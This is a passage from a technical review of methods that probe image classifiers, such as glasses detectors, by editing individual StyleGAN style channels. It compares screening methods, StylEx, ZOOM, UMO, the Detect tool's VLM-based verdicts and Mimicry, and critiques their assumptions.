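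The number of dimensions in a space may also affect its disentanglement score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on artificial codes with a known structure. One code was built to mix all the underlying factors, so its score should have stayed low. Instead, it rose from about 0.42 when the code had 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 when it had ten times as many. In the face study, W has about 17 dimensions per attribute and S has 293, so some of the gap between their scores of 0.54 and 0.75 could come from size alone.

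It is hard to say how much, because Joshi and colleagues used five factors and no real image generator. They also found an error in the opposite direction. A perfectly separated code lost points when one factor was a function of another, and attributes such as "young" and "grey hair" are at least related. They suggest, among other remedies, comparing spaces of equal size. Wu and colleagues had more or less done this already, since W+ and S are almost the same size. S still scored higher than W+, but by 0.09, compared with 0.21 over W. The faces used to compare S with W+ were unnatural mixtures, so the smaller gap isn't a clean estimate either. The ranking of the spaces still looks sound to me, but I wouldn't rely on the size of S's advantage.

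### Other generators

In *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022), Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues repeated the scoring for StyleGAN3, whose style space has 9,894 channels. They used one generator trained on aligned portraits, in which the face is always upright and centred, and one trained on unaligned portraits.

| Generator | Disentanglement, W | Disentanglement, S | Completeness, W | Completeness, S |
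|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

S scores highest in every row, and its lead is larger in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2. In the aligned StyleGAN3 generator, channels in S are more specific than in StyleGAN2, but each attribute is spread over more of them. This trade-off is good for testing, because a test pair is spoiled if the channel also changes other features, but not if other channels could have changed the same feature.

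These results extend the original study more than they check it. All three of its authors also worked on this one, the scoring follows the same procedure, and the images are again faces. The classifiers had been trained only on aligned portraits, so the team first had to roughly align the faces from the unaligned generator. They also tried to score W+, but the mixed images were so unnatural that they considered the classifiers' output unreliable and reported no figures. This problem is a reason for some caution about the earlier W+ comparison too, although StyleGAN2 handles such mixtures better than StyleGAN3.

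Outside human faces, the evidence is mostly example pictures. Alaluf and colleagues show edits in S that largely preserve an animal's fur colour and background, or the lake or road in a landscape. These edits follow directions through S, which can combine many channels, so they provide little evidence about single channels. Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, trained a StyleGAN2 model on macaques and looked for the channels behind two movements, opening the mouth and closing the eyes. They tracked each movement using the average of its five most responsive channels. In test images of 20 animals with 14 expressions, the two averages sorted the faces largely as intended. Some single channels also seemed dedicated to one feature, such as eye direction. Igaue and colleagues did not compute disentanglement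 scores or measure side effects on other features.

Chen and colleagues applied the 0.75 score to generators of dogs and cars as well as faces. They also fine-tuned each generator on a few thousand images from the tested classifier's dataset, which changes the weights that the styles act on. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Alaluf and colleagues scored a dog or car generator, and the share of locally active channels for cars was only half that for faces. A tester with a car generator would learn more from measuring the side effects of the channels used in the test than from a score for someone else's face generator.

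## How are the channels that sway a given classifier found?

Wu and colleagues started from a named attribute and looked for the channels that control it. Someone testing a glasses detector doesn't yet know which attributes it relies on, so they have to start from the detector's output and look for the channels that change it. Only a few of the face generator's 9,088 style channels change a particular detector's logit by much. A channel can also visibly change the picture, for example by altering the background, without changing the logit. Nobody can inspect 9,088 pairs of images for every face, so testers first use a program to shortlist channels.

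### Screening by sensitivity

Chen and colleagues built a tool called Detect, which makes a new shortlist for each generated face. They treat the generator G and the classifier F as one long function that takes in the styles s and returns the logit, y = F(G(s)). The sensitivity αᵢ of channel i is the change in y per unit of change in that channel. Detect offers three ways to estimate it, and the simplest is the gradient:

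αᵢ = ∂y / ∂sᵢ

Backpropagation, which is also used to adjust a network's weights during training, can compute the derivative of the logit with respect to every style channel at once. A single backward pass runs from the logit through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the styles. If the derivative for a channel is −0.05, raising that channel by 10 should lower the logit by about 0.5.

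That prediction can be well off, because a derivative describes a tiny change and Detect's actual step is 10. Take a face without glasses and a channel that adds them. A tiny step may not produce any visible frame, so the derivative could be close to zero even though the full step would move the logit a long way. Derivatives can also vary erratically between neighbouring points. SmoothGrad reduces this second problem by averaging the gradient over N slightly different copies of the styles:

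αᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ ∂y/∂sᵢ, computed at s + εⱼ

Each εⱼ is a vector of random noise. Chen and colleagues set N to 10, which means ten backward passes per face.

The third method, finite differences, needs no derivatives:

αᵢ = [F(G(s + Δeᵢ)) − F(G(s))] / Δ

Here eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The program adds a small amount Δ to one channel, redraws the face, runs the classifier and compares the two logits. This works even if the tester can only send images to the classifier and read the scores. But it takes one classifier run per channel, or 9,088 runs for a single face.

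With any of the three methods, Detect ranks the channels by the absolute value of α. It then uses the sign of α to decide whether to raise or lower each selected channel to reduce the classifier's confidence in its current answer. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on faces from 50 random seeds.

| Method | Mean drop in confidence (logit) | Standard deviation | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
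| Gradient | 0.506 | 1.230 | 5.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.581 | 1.287 | 5.8 |
| Finite differences | 0.062 | 0.385 | 139.5 |

All three standard deviations are larger than the means, so the drop was sometimes far above 0.5 and sometimes close to zero. Chen and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad, but its lead over the plain gradient is only 0.075. If each seed contributed one independent value, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.25, so the two methods could easily be equally good. SmoothGrad is still a reasonable choice because its nine extra backward passes add only about a third of a second. Most of the 5.5 seconds is therefore spent on something other than computing gradients.

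The poor result for finite differences is harder to attribute to chance. It is also odd, since for a small Δ the formula approximates the derivative that backpropagation computes. One possible cause is that when Δ is tiny, rounding errors can obscure the change in the logit, and so can the generator's noise inputs if the program draws new ones for each run. Another value of Δ might work much better, so the experiment is better evidence about this implementation than about the method. The method's slowness is a firmer objection, since at about 15 milliseconds per channel, one face takes more than two minutes.

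To decide how many channels to shortlist, Chen and colleagues counted the channels in each layer that lowered the logit by more than 1, and found that most were in the early layers. They therefore keep the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top 5 in each fine layer (those beyond 512 pixels). Keeping 15 in all 26 convolutions would give 390 candidates, so the shortlist contains at most about 4% of all channels.

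They set these quotas on faces and reused them for dogs and cars, arguing that sensitivity depends mainly on StyleGAN's structure. That is doubtful for a classifier that relies on texture or colour, which the fine layers control. Their car detector reacted to irrelevant features spread fairly evenly across all the layers, so a quota of 5 may have excluded some of the channels that sway it.

### Training the generator with the classifier

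Screening can only find features that the generator can produce. Suppose a glasses detector relies on reflections in the lenses, but the generator can't produce them. No channel controls reflections, so screening misses this flaw and the detector appears not to have it.

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with StylEx, a version of StyleGAN2 trained for one particular classifier. The classifier stays fixed while an encoder, a generator and a discriminator are trained. The encoder E turns a photograph x into a vector w, which replaces the vector that StyleGAN normally computes from random numbers. StylEx appends the classifier's output, C(x), to w and computes the styles from the combined vector. The generator uses these styles to produce x′, a reconstruction of the photograph, and the discriminator judges whether x′ looks real.

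The encoder lets a tester start from a real photograph instead of a random face. Appending the classifier's output, C(x), makes every style channel depend partly on that output, which should give the generator more channels that affect the classifier's decision.

Training minimises the sum of four losses, each of which measures a different kind of error:

- The adversarial loss comes from the discriminator, as in any GAN.
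- The path regularisation is StyleGAN2's usual penalty on uneven steps in W.
- The reconstruction loss adds up three differences between x and x′: in their pixels, in a measure of perceived similarity called LPIPS, and in the vectors that the encoder computes from them.
- The classifier loss compares the classifier's output for the reconstruction with its output for the original.

The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities for a photograph and for its reconstruction. It is zero when they agree and grows as they move apart. If a detector gives the photograph a 90% probability of glasses and the reconstruction 88%, the loss is about 0.002. If the reconstruction gets only 50%, the loss is about 0.51. Blurred frames on the glasses may hardly affect the pixel difference, but they increase the classifier loss if they lower the detector's probability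 of glasses.

In *Introducing StylEx*, a post on Google's research blog, Lang and Mosseri (2022) use retinal scans to show why the generator should be trained with the classifier. Signs of disease can be so small that a generator trained only for visual similarity leaves them out. When the team trained a generator on retinal scans without the classifier, all the generated images fell into the "healthy" class.

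The classifier loss rewards any pattern that reproduces the classifier's output, including patterns that people cannot see or name. The other losses limit such patterns but don't rule them out, so someone still has to check that the channels found in a StylEx generator control recognisable features.

### How AttFind selects channels

After training, Lang and colleagues search the style space with an algorithm called AttFind. To learn what makes an age classifier answer "young", they give it a set of images that the classifier labels "old". AttFind then proceeds as follows:

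1. In every image, change one channel at a time, once upwards and once downwards, and record how much the logit for "young" rises or falls.
2. Average these effects over the images, separately for each channel and direction. Discard a channel if both directions raise the logit on average, because its effect is inconsistent.
3. Select the channel and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Remove the images in which this change raised the logit by more than a threshold t, since the selected channel is enough to explain them.
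5. Repeat with the remaining images and channels until the list has the desired length or no images are left.

An invented example with four images and a threshold of 1 shows what the removal step does. Each number is the increase in the logit for "young".

| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average, all images | Average, images 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | – |
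| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

AttFind selects A first and removes images 1 and 2. In the second round it selects C, although B had a higher average than C at the start. This produces a short list of channels that covers as many images as possible, which is useful for explaining the classifier. However, a tester who wants every feature that sways the classifier might miss B, which could control a separate spurious feature that affects the classifier on the same faces as A.

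AttFind measures how a change of realistic size affects the output, so it can find a channel whose effect appears only after a large step, which a gradient can miss. It requires two edited images per channel for every starting image, or 2.5 million images in the first round for 5,000 channels and 250 starting images. Later rounds can reuse the measurements.

The channels with the largest average effect may not be the ones that matter for a particular photograph, so Lang and colleagues offer two ways to choose channels for a single image. Independent selection changes each channel by itself and returns those with the largest effects on that image. For one face that an age classifier labeled old, it returned five channels that each changed the output considerably. Subset selection starts with the most influential channel, then keeps adding the channel with the largest further effect, while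 keeping the earlier changes, until the predicted class flips. On one diseased leaf, three channels had small effects separately but together changed the prediction to "healthy". Only independent selection produces pairs for a single-feature test, because an image from subset selection differs from the original in several ways.

### How well does StylEx work?

Lang and colleagues evaluated StylEx on classifiers with at least 95% accuracy. For each classifier, they took 1,000 random images, changed up to ten of the top channels together, and counted how often the predicted class flipped. They repeated the test on an ordinary StyleGAN2, once with channels chosen by AttFind and once with channels chosen by Wu and colleagues' ranking.

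| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

On faces, nearly all of the gain comes from AttFind. Wu and colleagues' ranking finds channels whose values correlate with a label, while AttFind looks for channels that change the classifier's output when they are altered. Switching from the ranking to AttFind raised the flip rate on the age classifier from 16.9% to 93.0%. Training the generator around the classifier added less than one percentage point, so Chen and colleagues' decision to test their glasses detectors without retraining it for each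 one looks reasonable.

For images other than faces, the special training makes a large difference, especially for leaves, wild cats and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten channels was rarely enough, but changing 40 flipped the classification of 94% of the images. These percentages are weak evidence about single features, because each flip may have taken as many as ten changes.

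Two user studies tested whether people could recognise what a channel does. In the first, people watched two animations of one channel, then picked which of two further animations showed the same channel, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' channels | StylEx's channels |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 98.3% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91% | 91.6% |
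| Cats or dogs | 65% | 93.3% |

In the second study, other people described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the age classifier's top channel. For all but one of StylEx's channels, all the descriptions had at least one word in common, compared with fewer than half of Wu and colleagues' channels. The studies show that most channels have a recognisable main effect, but not that it is the only effect, because participants named just the most prominent change.

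Independent checks have been partial. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, could obtain trained weights only for the age classifier, and Google could not release the training code because it depended on internal software. The researchers rebuilt the networks, loaded the weights and recovered the original top channels: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. However, the original paper gives a probability of 17% for an image that scored 39% in both Google's notebook and the rebuilt version.

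A second replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on three datasets of smaller images and supported the original claims. It also found that changing more attributes at once worsened image quality, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. This is another reason to prefer independent selection for tests.

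Training time is the main practical obstacle. Van de Geijn and colleagues needed nine hours on one older graphics processor to train a model on digits only 32 pixels wide, and they estimated that a high-resolution StyleGAN would take around 40 days on a single processor. A team comparing two glasses detectors with StylEx would have to train two generators, so a difference between the results might come from the generators instead of the detectors.

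### Searching with words

A tester who already suspects certain features can search for those directly. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, do this with a method called ZOOM, which takes a list of features in plain English. ZOOM relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that turns both pictures and text into vectors in a common space. To get a direction for glasses, it subtracts CLIP's vector for "a face" from its vector for "a face with eyeglasses":

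Δt = CLIP("a face with eyeglasses") − CLIP("a face")

This difference, Δt, describes a change in meaning, which must be converted into a change in style channels. Beforehand, a program alters each channel in turn and records in a matrix M how CLIP's vector for the image changes. Multiplying M by Δt estimates how relevant each channel is to glasses. ZOOM drops the channels whose estimated relevance falls below a threshold and keeps the rest as the direction Δs, which can therefore combine many channels.

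For each face, ZOOM then looks for the amount of change that most misleads the classifier. It moves along the chosen direction by gradient descent, in whichever sense works, with a fixed limit on the distance. The loss has three parts. The first pushes the classifier towards the opposite answer, the second preserves the overall structure of the image, and the third keeps CLIP's judgement of the tested attribute unchanged. Without the third part, the quickest way to fool a glasses detector would be to remove the glasses. The sensitivity score for a feature is the average change in the classifier's probability at the end of this search:

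h = average of |f(x) − f(x̂)|

Here f is the classifier's probability, x the original face and x̂ the edited one.

Luo and colleagues checked the scores on a deliberately biased classifier. They trained it to judge age using 10,000 photographs of young people with bangs, 10,000 of older people without bangs, and only 100 of each remaining combination. ZOOM correctly gave bangs the highest score. With AttGAN, a generator trained with labels for 15 attributes, bangs also ranked first, but the classifier appeared less sensitive to the other attributes. They attribute this to AttGAN's better separation of attributes. If they are right, some of the sensitivity ZOOM measured for other attributes is spurious, because edits meant for those attributes also changed the bangs.

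ZOOM found that bushy eyebrows were especially influential on a normally trained glasses classifier, and Chen and colleagues later found an effect of eyebrows too. The two results support each other only partly, because both depend on StyleGAN2 models trained on the same portraits. If those models tend to alter the frames of the glasses when they change the eyebrows, that could explain both results.

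Luo and colleagues also used CLIP to measure what their edits changed in 1,000 images. The intended attribute usually changed most, but they had also used CLIP to choose the edit directions, so this check would miss any feature that CLIP confuses with another. Human judgements are more informative. In a study with 34 participants, they agreed that the edited faces kept their correct label in 91% to 94% of cases, and the edited animals in 88% to 90%. For the remaining images, a changed prediction might be correct.

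ZOOM scores only the features that people think to list, so its results also depend on that list. With five features, it flipped an age classifier's answer on 62% of images. Adding beards, smiles and lipstick raised this to 91%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, removed the need for a list. Their method, UMO, searches for a change to the styles that misleads the classifier on many images, while penalizing the total size of the change. It then names the change by comparing the before-and-after images with candidate descriptions written by the language model GPT-4. They planted a bias in each of three classifiers. UMO ranked the planted bias first for two of them, smiling for the gender classifier and lipstick for the glasses classifier. For the age classifier, which was biased towards bangs, it ranked brown hair first and bangs second. Wang and colleagues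 consider brown hair a real bias as well, because 86% of the brown-haired faces in CelebA are labelled "young". The strength of that link depends on the share of "young" faces in the whole dataset.

### What each method requires

In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube fit a linear map from the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer to the space W of StyleGAN-XL, a generator that covers all the classes of ImageNet. They can then change one unit of the classifier and see what image the generator produces. This takes much less computation than StylEx, which they criticise as computationally demanding. But a change in W shifts many style channels at once, so the method is better suited to finding out what a unit represents than to testing a single feature.

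| Method | Access to the classifier | New generator for each classifier? | Feature names needed beforehand? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | gradients | no | no | one channel |
| Finite differences | outputs only | no | no | one channel |
| AttFind with an ordinary StyleGAN2 | outputs only | no | no | one channel |
| StylEx | gradients, during training | yes | no | one channel, or several with subset selection |
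| ZOOM | gradients | no | yes | a named direction in S |
| UMO | gradients | no | no | a learned direction in S |
| *Linking in Style* | internal activations | no, only a linear map | no | a point in W |

A developer who has the glasses detector's weights can use SmoothGrad to get a shortlist of channels for each face in seconds. An outside tester who sees only the scores can run AttFind on an ordinary face generator, which did almost as well as StylEx on faces. For scans or leaves, the flip rates suggest that StylEx is worth training. ZOOM is useful for checking a specific suspicion, such as that the classifier relies on eyebrows, if the tester also checks what else the edit changed.

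On a glasses detector, SmoothGrad and AttFind should both rank the channels that add or remove glasses near the top, so a high rank does not mean that a channel reveals a fault.

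## How does a channel change become a test with a verdict?

Detect, which Chen and colleagues released as a preprint, separates the channels that add or remove glasses from the rest with a vision-language model (VLM), a model that answers text questions about images. It then tests the two groups by different rules. For a glasses detector, the full procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random vector z, compute the styles, generate a face and record the detector's logit.
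2. Shortlist the style channels to which the logit is most sensitive.
3. Change each shortlisted channel by a fixed step and keep those that lower the detector's confidence a lot. Chen and colleagues call these channels influential.
4. Use the VLM to judge whether each influential channel adds or removes glasses.
5. For the channels that do, adjust the step until the face lies close to the decision boundary.
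6. Use the VLM to label these boundary faces. Faces in which some other feature changed keep their original label.

When generating images, Chen and colleagues also apply truncation, which pulls w towards its average and makes the images more typical and less likely to have flaws. They keep 70% of w's distance from the average for faces and dogs, and 50% for cars.

### Relevant, irrelevant and spurious features

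To define the verdicts, Chen and colleagues call a factor φ in the latent space a feature if people can interpret it and it measurably changes the image. They write x ~φ x′ for two images that differ only in φ, label(x) for the correct label of x, and Fₜ(x) for the classifier's logit for class t on image x.

- φ is task-relevant if label(x) ≠ label(x′) for at least one pair x ~φ x′.
- φ is task-irrelevant if label(x) = label(x′) for every such pair.
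- φ is spurious if it is task-irrelevant and |Fₜ(x′) − Fₜ(x)| > τ for at least one such pair, where τ is a threshold chosen by the tester.

Every feature is either relevant or irrelevant. This depends only on the correct labels, so it is the same for every classifier, but whether a feature is spurious depends on the classifier being tested.

One pair can prove that a feature is relevant, but Detect can only estimate irrelevance from a sample, since any untested face might be an exception. One pair is also enough to label an irrelevant feature spurious. Eyebrows would get the same label whether a detector reacted to them on one face in a thousand or on every face, so a tester also needs to report how often the reaction occurs.

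### The direction and size of the step

Detect changes a channel by δ, which depends on the channel's sensitivity α and, for a binary classifier, on the logit y:

δ = −ε × sign(α) × sign(y)

The step size ε is 10 for every channel. The sign of y matters because a binary detector has only one logit for two answers. The step has to lower the logit to weaken the answer "glasses" and raise it to weaken "no glasses". For example, if a channel has a sensitivity of −0.05 and the face has a logit of 2, Detect raises the channel by 10, which should lower the logit. If the face has a logit of −3, Detect lowers the same channel by 10, which should raise the logit towards zero.

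A classifier with many classes has a separate logit for the class it currently predicts, so weakening the answer always means lowering that logit. The last factor then drops out:

δ = −ε × sign(α)

Detect tries only this direction. If the slope at the starting point is misleading, the full step may strengthen the classifier's answer, and Detect will discard a channel that would have weakened it if changed the other way. AttFind avoids this problem by changing each channel in both directions.

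### Two oracles

In the first round, Detect applies the confidence oracle to every shortlisted channel. It keeps a channel if the step weakens the classifier's answer by more than 40% of the original logit:

τ = 0.4 × |y|

Chen and colleagues chose this threshold to catch substantial shifts without reacting to minor fluctuations. Because the threshold is relative to the starting logit, the same shift can count on one face and not on another. At a logit of 8, the drop must exceed 3.2, which would take the probability of glasses from 99.97% to 99.2%. At a logit of 0.5, a drop of just over 0.2 is enough, which would take the probability from 62% to 57%.

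The threshold becomes very small near the decision boundary. At a logit of 0.05 it is only 0.02, and small changes in texture might shift the logit by more than that. Wu and colleagues found that classifier logits shifted slightly when they kept a face's styles fixed and changed only the generator's noise inputs. They used such pairs as a control group to show how much of a measured change was classifier noise. A tester using Detect could do the same and ignore any shift no larger than those in the control group.

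The relative threshold is also harder to justify for a classifier with many classes. Such a classifier usually computes probabilities from the differences between its logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same but changes the value of 40% of a logit.

The second round uses the misclassification oracle and covers only the task-relevant channels. A large shift in the logit is expected here, so Detect checks whether the predicted class changes. If it does, hill climbing makes small adjustments to the step and keeps those that improve the result, to find the smallest change that still crosses the decision boundary. In the published algorithm, this refinement starts only after the full step has changed the class, so a channel that would need a larger step, such as 12, produces no boundary image.

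### An example with invented numbers

In this example with invented numbers, a detector gives a face with glasses a logit of 2.0, so the confidence threshold is 0.8. The shortlist contains three channels.

| What the channel changes | Sensitivity | Step | New logit | Drop | Influential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.20 | −10 | −3.0 | 5.0 | yes |
| Eyebrows | −0.10 | +10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |
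| Background | 0.03 | −10 | 1.7 | 0.3 | no |

Detect drops the background channel because 0.3 is below the threshold. The VLM then classifies the first channel as removing the glasses and the eyebrow channel as leaving them in place. The eyebrow channel is therefore spurious, and the face with thicker eyebrows keeps its label, "glasses". Detect records a robustness failure even though the detector still classifies that face correctly.

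The glasses channel goes on to the second round. The full step of −10 changed the predicted class, so hill climbing tries smaller steps. A step of −5 gives a logit of 0.4, which is still "glasses", and −6 gives −0.2. The search ends at −5.7, where the logit is −0.02. There the frames are thin and pale, and the detector outputs "no glasses".

Whether this answer is a mistake depends on what the face now shows. If the VLM still labels it "glasses", the detector has misclassified it, which Chen and colleagues would count as a failure to generalise. If the VLM labels it "no glasses", the detector's answer is correct. If the VLM labels it "ambiguous", there is no correct label to check the detector against. A good glasses detector's confidence should drop at about the point where people become unsure, so many of its boundary faces may have no correct label, like SINVAD's ambiguous digits.

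### How the VLM judges a channel

To judge a channel, the VLM receives one image that combines the original face, the face after the change, and a mask highlighting where the two differ. The prompt instructs it to use the mask as support and answer either that eyeglasses have appeared or disappeared, or that they remain the same.

Detect repeats this for several faces changed through the same channel and takes a majority vote. If most of the answers are that the glasses changed, the channel is relevant. Otherwise it is irrelevant, and since changing it has already shifted the logit by more than the threshold, Detect labels it spurious.

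The vote protects the result from occasional VLM errors, but it departs from the formal definition, in which one label-changing pair makes a feature relevant. Suppose a channel removes the glasses from four faces out of ten and only alters the eyebrows on the rest. The majority vote classifies the channel as spurious, and Detect then restores the label "glasses" to the four faces that no longer have any. If the detector correctly outputs "no glasses" for those four, the test counts them as failures. Judging each pair separately would avoid this, but then a single VLM error could reverse a verdict.

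Chen and colleagues also use a channel's layer as a clue to its relevance. They observe that channels in the coarse and middle layers tend to be relevant, while those in the fine layers tend to alter superficial features such as lighting and colour. This works for glasses, which the coarse layers control, but it would be misleading for a classifier that judges lighting or colour.

For boundary faces, the VLM has the simpler task of judging whether the person in a single portrait is wearing eyeglasses. It answers "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and the prompt specifies "ambiguous" for poor or unclear images. These faces need new labels because the change was meant to affect the glasses, so the original label may no longer be correct.

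### Checking the VLM against people

To see how far they could trust these judgements, Chen and colleagues compared seven VLMs with human annotators recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 69 participants answered 1,069 questions, or about 15 each. The team discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks. They measured how often each VLM agreed with individual annotators and with their majority, both when judging whether a change was relevant and when labelling boundary images.

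When labelling boundary images, all the VLMs except the smaller of two Mistral models nearly reached the human upper bound for agreement with people. Judging relevance was harder, and the models' results differed more. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human answers. Chen and colleagues used the Qwen model for the rest of their experiments because it had good agreement, low cost and short response times.

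The VLM is less reliable on the harder task, which decides whether a channel counts as spurious and therefore whether a detector is said to rely on a shortcut. Majority voting should help if the VLM's errors are scattered across faces, but not if it misjudges the same kind of change every time, for example by overlooking rimless glasses. The team also selected the Qwen model on the same questions it used to measure agreement, so the model's agreement on new questions may be a little lower.

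### Detect*: testing without the relevance step

When a VLM cannot assess relevance well enough, or there is nothing for it to assess, Chen and colleagues use a reduced version called Detect*. It skips the confidence oracle and the relevance check, and applies the misclassification oracle to every shortlisted channel. If a step changes the predicted class, hill climbing refines it as before. Detect* is also easier to compare with older test generators, which do not sort features by relevance either.

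Detect*, which skips the relevance step, can be used for tasks that require expert knowledge. A general-purpose VLM may not know whether a slightly longer muzzle turns one dog breed into another, or whether a faint mark on a medical scan matters. Chen and colleagues therefore use Detect* on a classifier of 78 dog breeds. This classifier is right on only 87.9% of its test photographs, which they consider another reason to skip the relevance step. Many of its errors come from confusing similar breeds or from insufficient training, so searching for shortcuts would be less informative than it is for a nearly perfect glasses detector.

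Without the relevance step, however, a changed prediction has no clear verdict. If a dog's muzzle grows and the classifier predicts another breed, the prediction may be wrong, or the edit may have changed the dog's breed. A tester can use such images to explore the decision boundary, but needs a dog expert to check them before reporting any as errors.

The other use is for generators that produce only one class. Because a car generator produces only cars, Chen and colleagues treat every change as a variation within the class and every channel as irrelevant. This assumption is weakest when the class has unclear boundaries. The car detector they tested was right on 78.83% of real car photographs when only "car" counted as correct, and on 97.63% when "truck" also counted, because some of the vehicles could be either. A channel that makes a generated car taller and boxier might produce another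 ambiguous vehicle, for which "truck" would be a defensible answer.

### Should every channel move by 10?

Chen and colleagues tuned the step of 10 to produce visible changes without artefacts. They argue that it doesn't need to be adjusted for each dataset or classifier, because the values in S stay within stable numerical ranges after the affine transformations. But this argument is about the whole space, and individual channels can still have very different spreads. If one channel has a standard deviation of 2 across random faces and another has 20, a step of 10 is five standard deviations for the first and half a standard deviation for the second.

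A step of five standard deviations could produce a face well outside the generator's normal range. Wu and colleagues warn that overly strong edits give unrealistic images, to which classifiers respond in unexpected ways. A detector's response to such a face is weak evidence of how it handles real ones. A step of half a standard deviation may change the face so little that the detector seems not to use a feature it relies on.

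The first round matters most here because hill climbing shrinks the step only for relevant channels, so a spurious verdict is always based on the full step of 10. Screening has the same weakness because it measures sensitivity as the change in the logit per raw unit. A channel with a wide spread can have a low sensitivity and miss the shortlist, even if its ordinary variation changes the logit a lot.

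For the tRGB channels, Wu and colleagues used this rule:

new style = old style + n × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the channel over 500,000 random style vectors, and n is a random number that sets the strength. Detect could use the same scale by replacing ε with a fixed multiple of σ and ranking the channels by |α| × σ. The standard deviations take little compute, because styles can be computed without generating images. The tester would still have to choose the multiple. In the tRGB experiment, n had a standard deviation of 15, which would probably be far too large for a channel that controls face shape.

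Wu and colleagues instead fitted the step to each face when they measured attribute dependency. They used bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible steps, to reach the required change in the target logit to within 5% of that logit's standard deviation. They set an upper limit by hand to keep the images realistic, and left out a face if the search failed after 20 attempts. This makes edits comparable by their effect on the image, as far as a classifier can measure it. Detect can't use this method directly, because the feature a channel will change isn't known beforehand, so there is no target attribute to measure.

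### What the VLM's answer leaves out

In the relevance prompt, Chen and colleagues instruct the VLM to "ignore irrelevant changes such as lighting or color tone". They limit the check to the task feature because Detect only has to establish whether the channel expresses the concept the classifier is meant to recognise. Without this limit, the VLM might label a channel relevant just because a shadow moved across the glasses. They also acknowledge that no generator separates features perfectly, and they have a rule for disregarding small incidental changes.

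The narrow question is adequate for sorting channels, but it doesn't record what else changed. Consider three channels that all thicken the eyebrows. The first changes nothing else, the second also widens the face, and the third also makes the glasses' frames thinner. The person still wears glasses in every image, so the correct answer for all three channels is that the eyeglasses remain the same. Detect would label all three spurious if they lowered the logit enough, although only the first tests the eyebrows alone.

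The answer also doesn't show that the eyebrows changed. To report that a detector relies on "eyebrow height", a person or another program has to look at the images again and decide which visible change to name. Because the question is only whether glasses are present, a change in the glasses themselves can also count as irrelevant, and Chen and colleagues list frame style among one detector's spurious features.

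Comparing the VLM's answers with those of human annotators cannot reveal these omissions if the annotators also judge only whether the glasses changed. Both can agree that the glasses are still there without mentioning that the face is wider. The difference mask shows where something changed, but the VLM's answer does not include that information. A second prompt could give the VLM the same three pictures and ask it to list every visible difference, and people could check a sample of those lists for missing changes.

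## What have these tests shown about real classifiers?

Chen and colleagues ran Detect on a car detector and on classifiers of glasses, gender and dog breeds. They compared it with Mimicry, an older StyleGAN-based tool that all three of them had helped build. Mimicry also searches for images near the decision boundary, but it changes many style channels at once, so the comparison shows what a tester gains and loses by changing only one.

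### Mixing two classes with Mimicry

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) introduced Mimicry in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*. The tool needs the classifier's output probabilities but no access to its weights. It also needs a version of StyleGAN that takes a class label, such as "car" or "truck", along with the random vector z. To make a test image, Mimicry proceeds as follows:

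1. Generate an image of the chosen class. If the classifier already gets it wrong, start again with another image.
2. Take the class that the classifier considers second most likely as the target, and draw a vector w for an image of that class.
3. Mix the two vectors layer by layer, with a separate weight κ for each layer: w′ = κ × w(original) + (1 − κ) × w(target).
4. Use an evolutionary algorithm to find weights that leave the classifier undecided between the two classes.

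If p₁ is the probability of the original class and p₂ that of the target, the algorithm tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

If a classifier gives a picture a 90% probability of "car" and 6% of "truck", the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum is 0.84 / 0.96, or 0.875. If a mixed picture gets 49% and 47%, the result falls to 0.02. The algorithm also rewards new combinations of weights, to avoid settling too early on one solution, and switches to another target class if the boundary with that class is closer.

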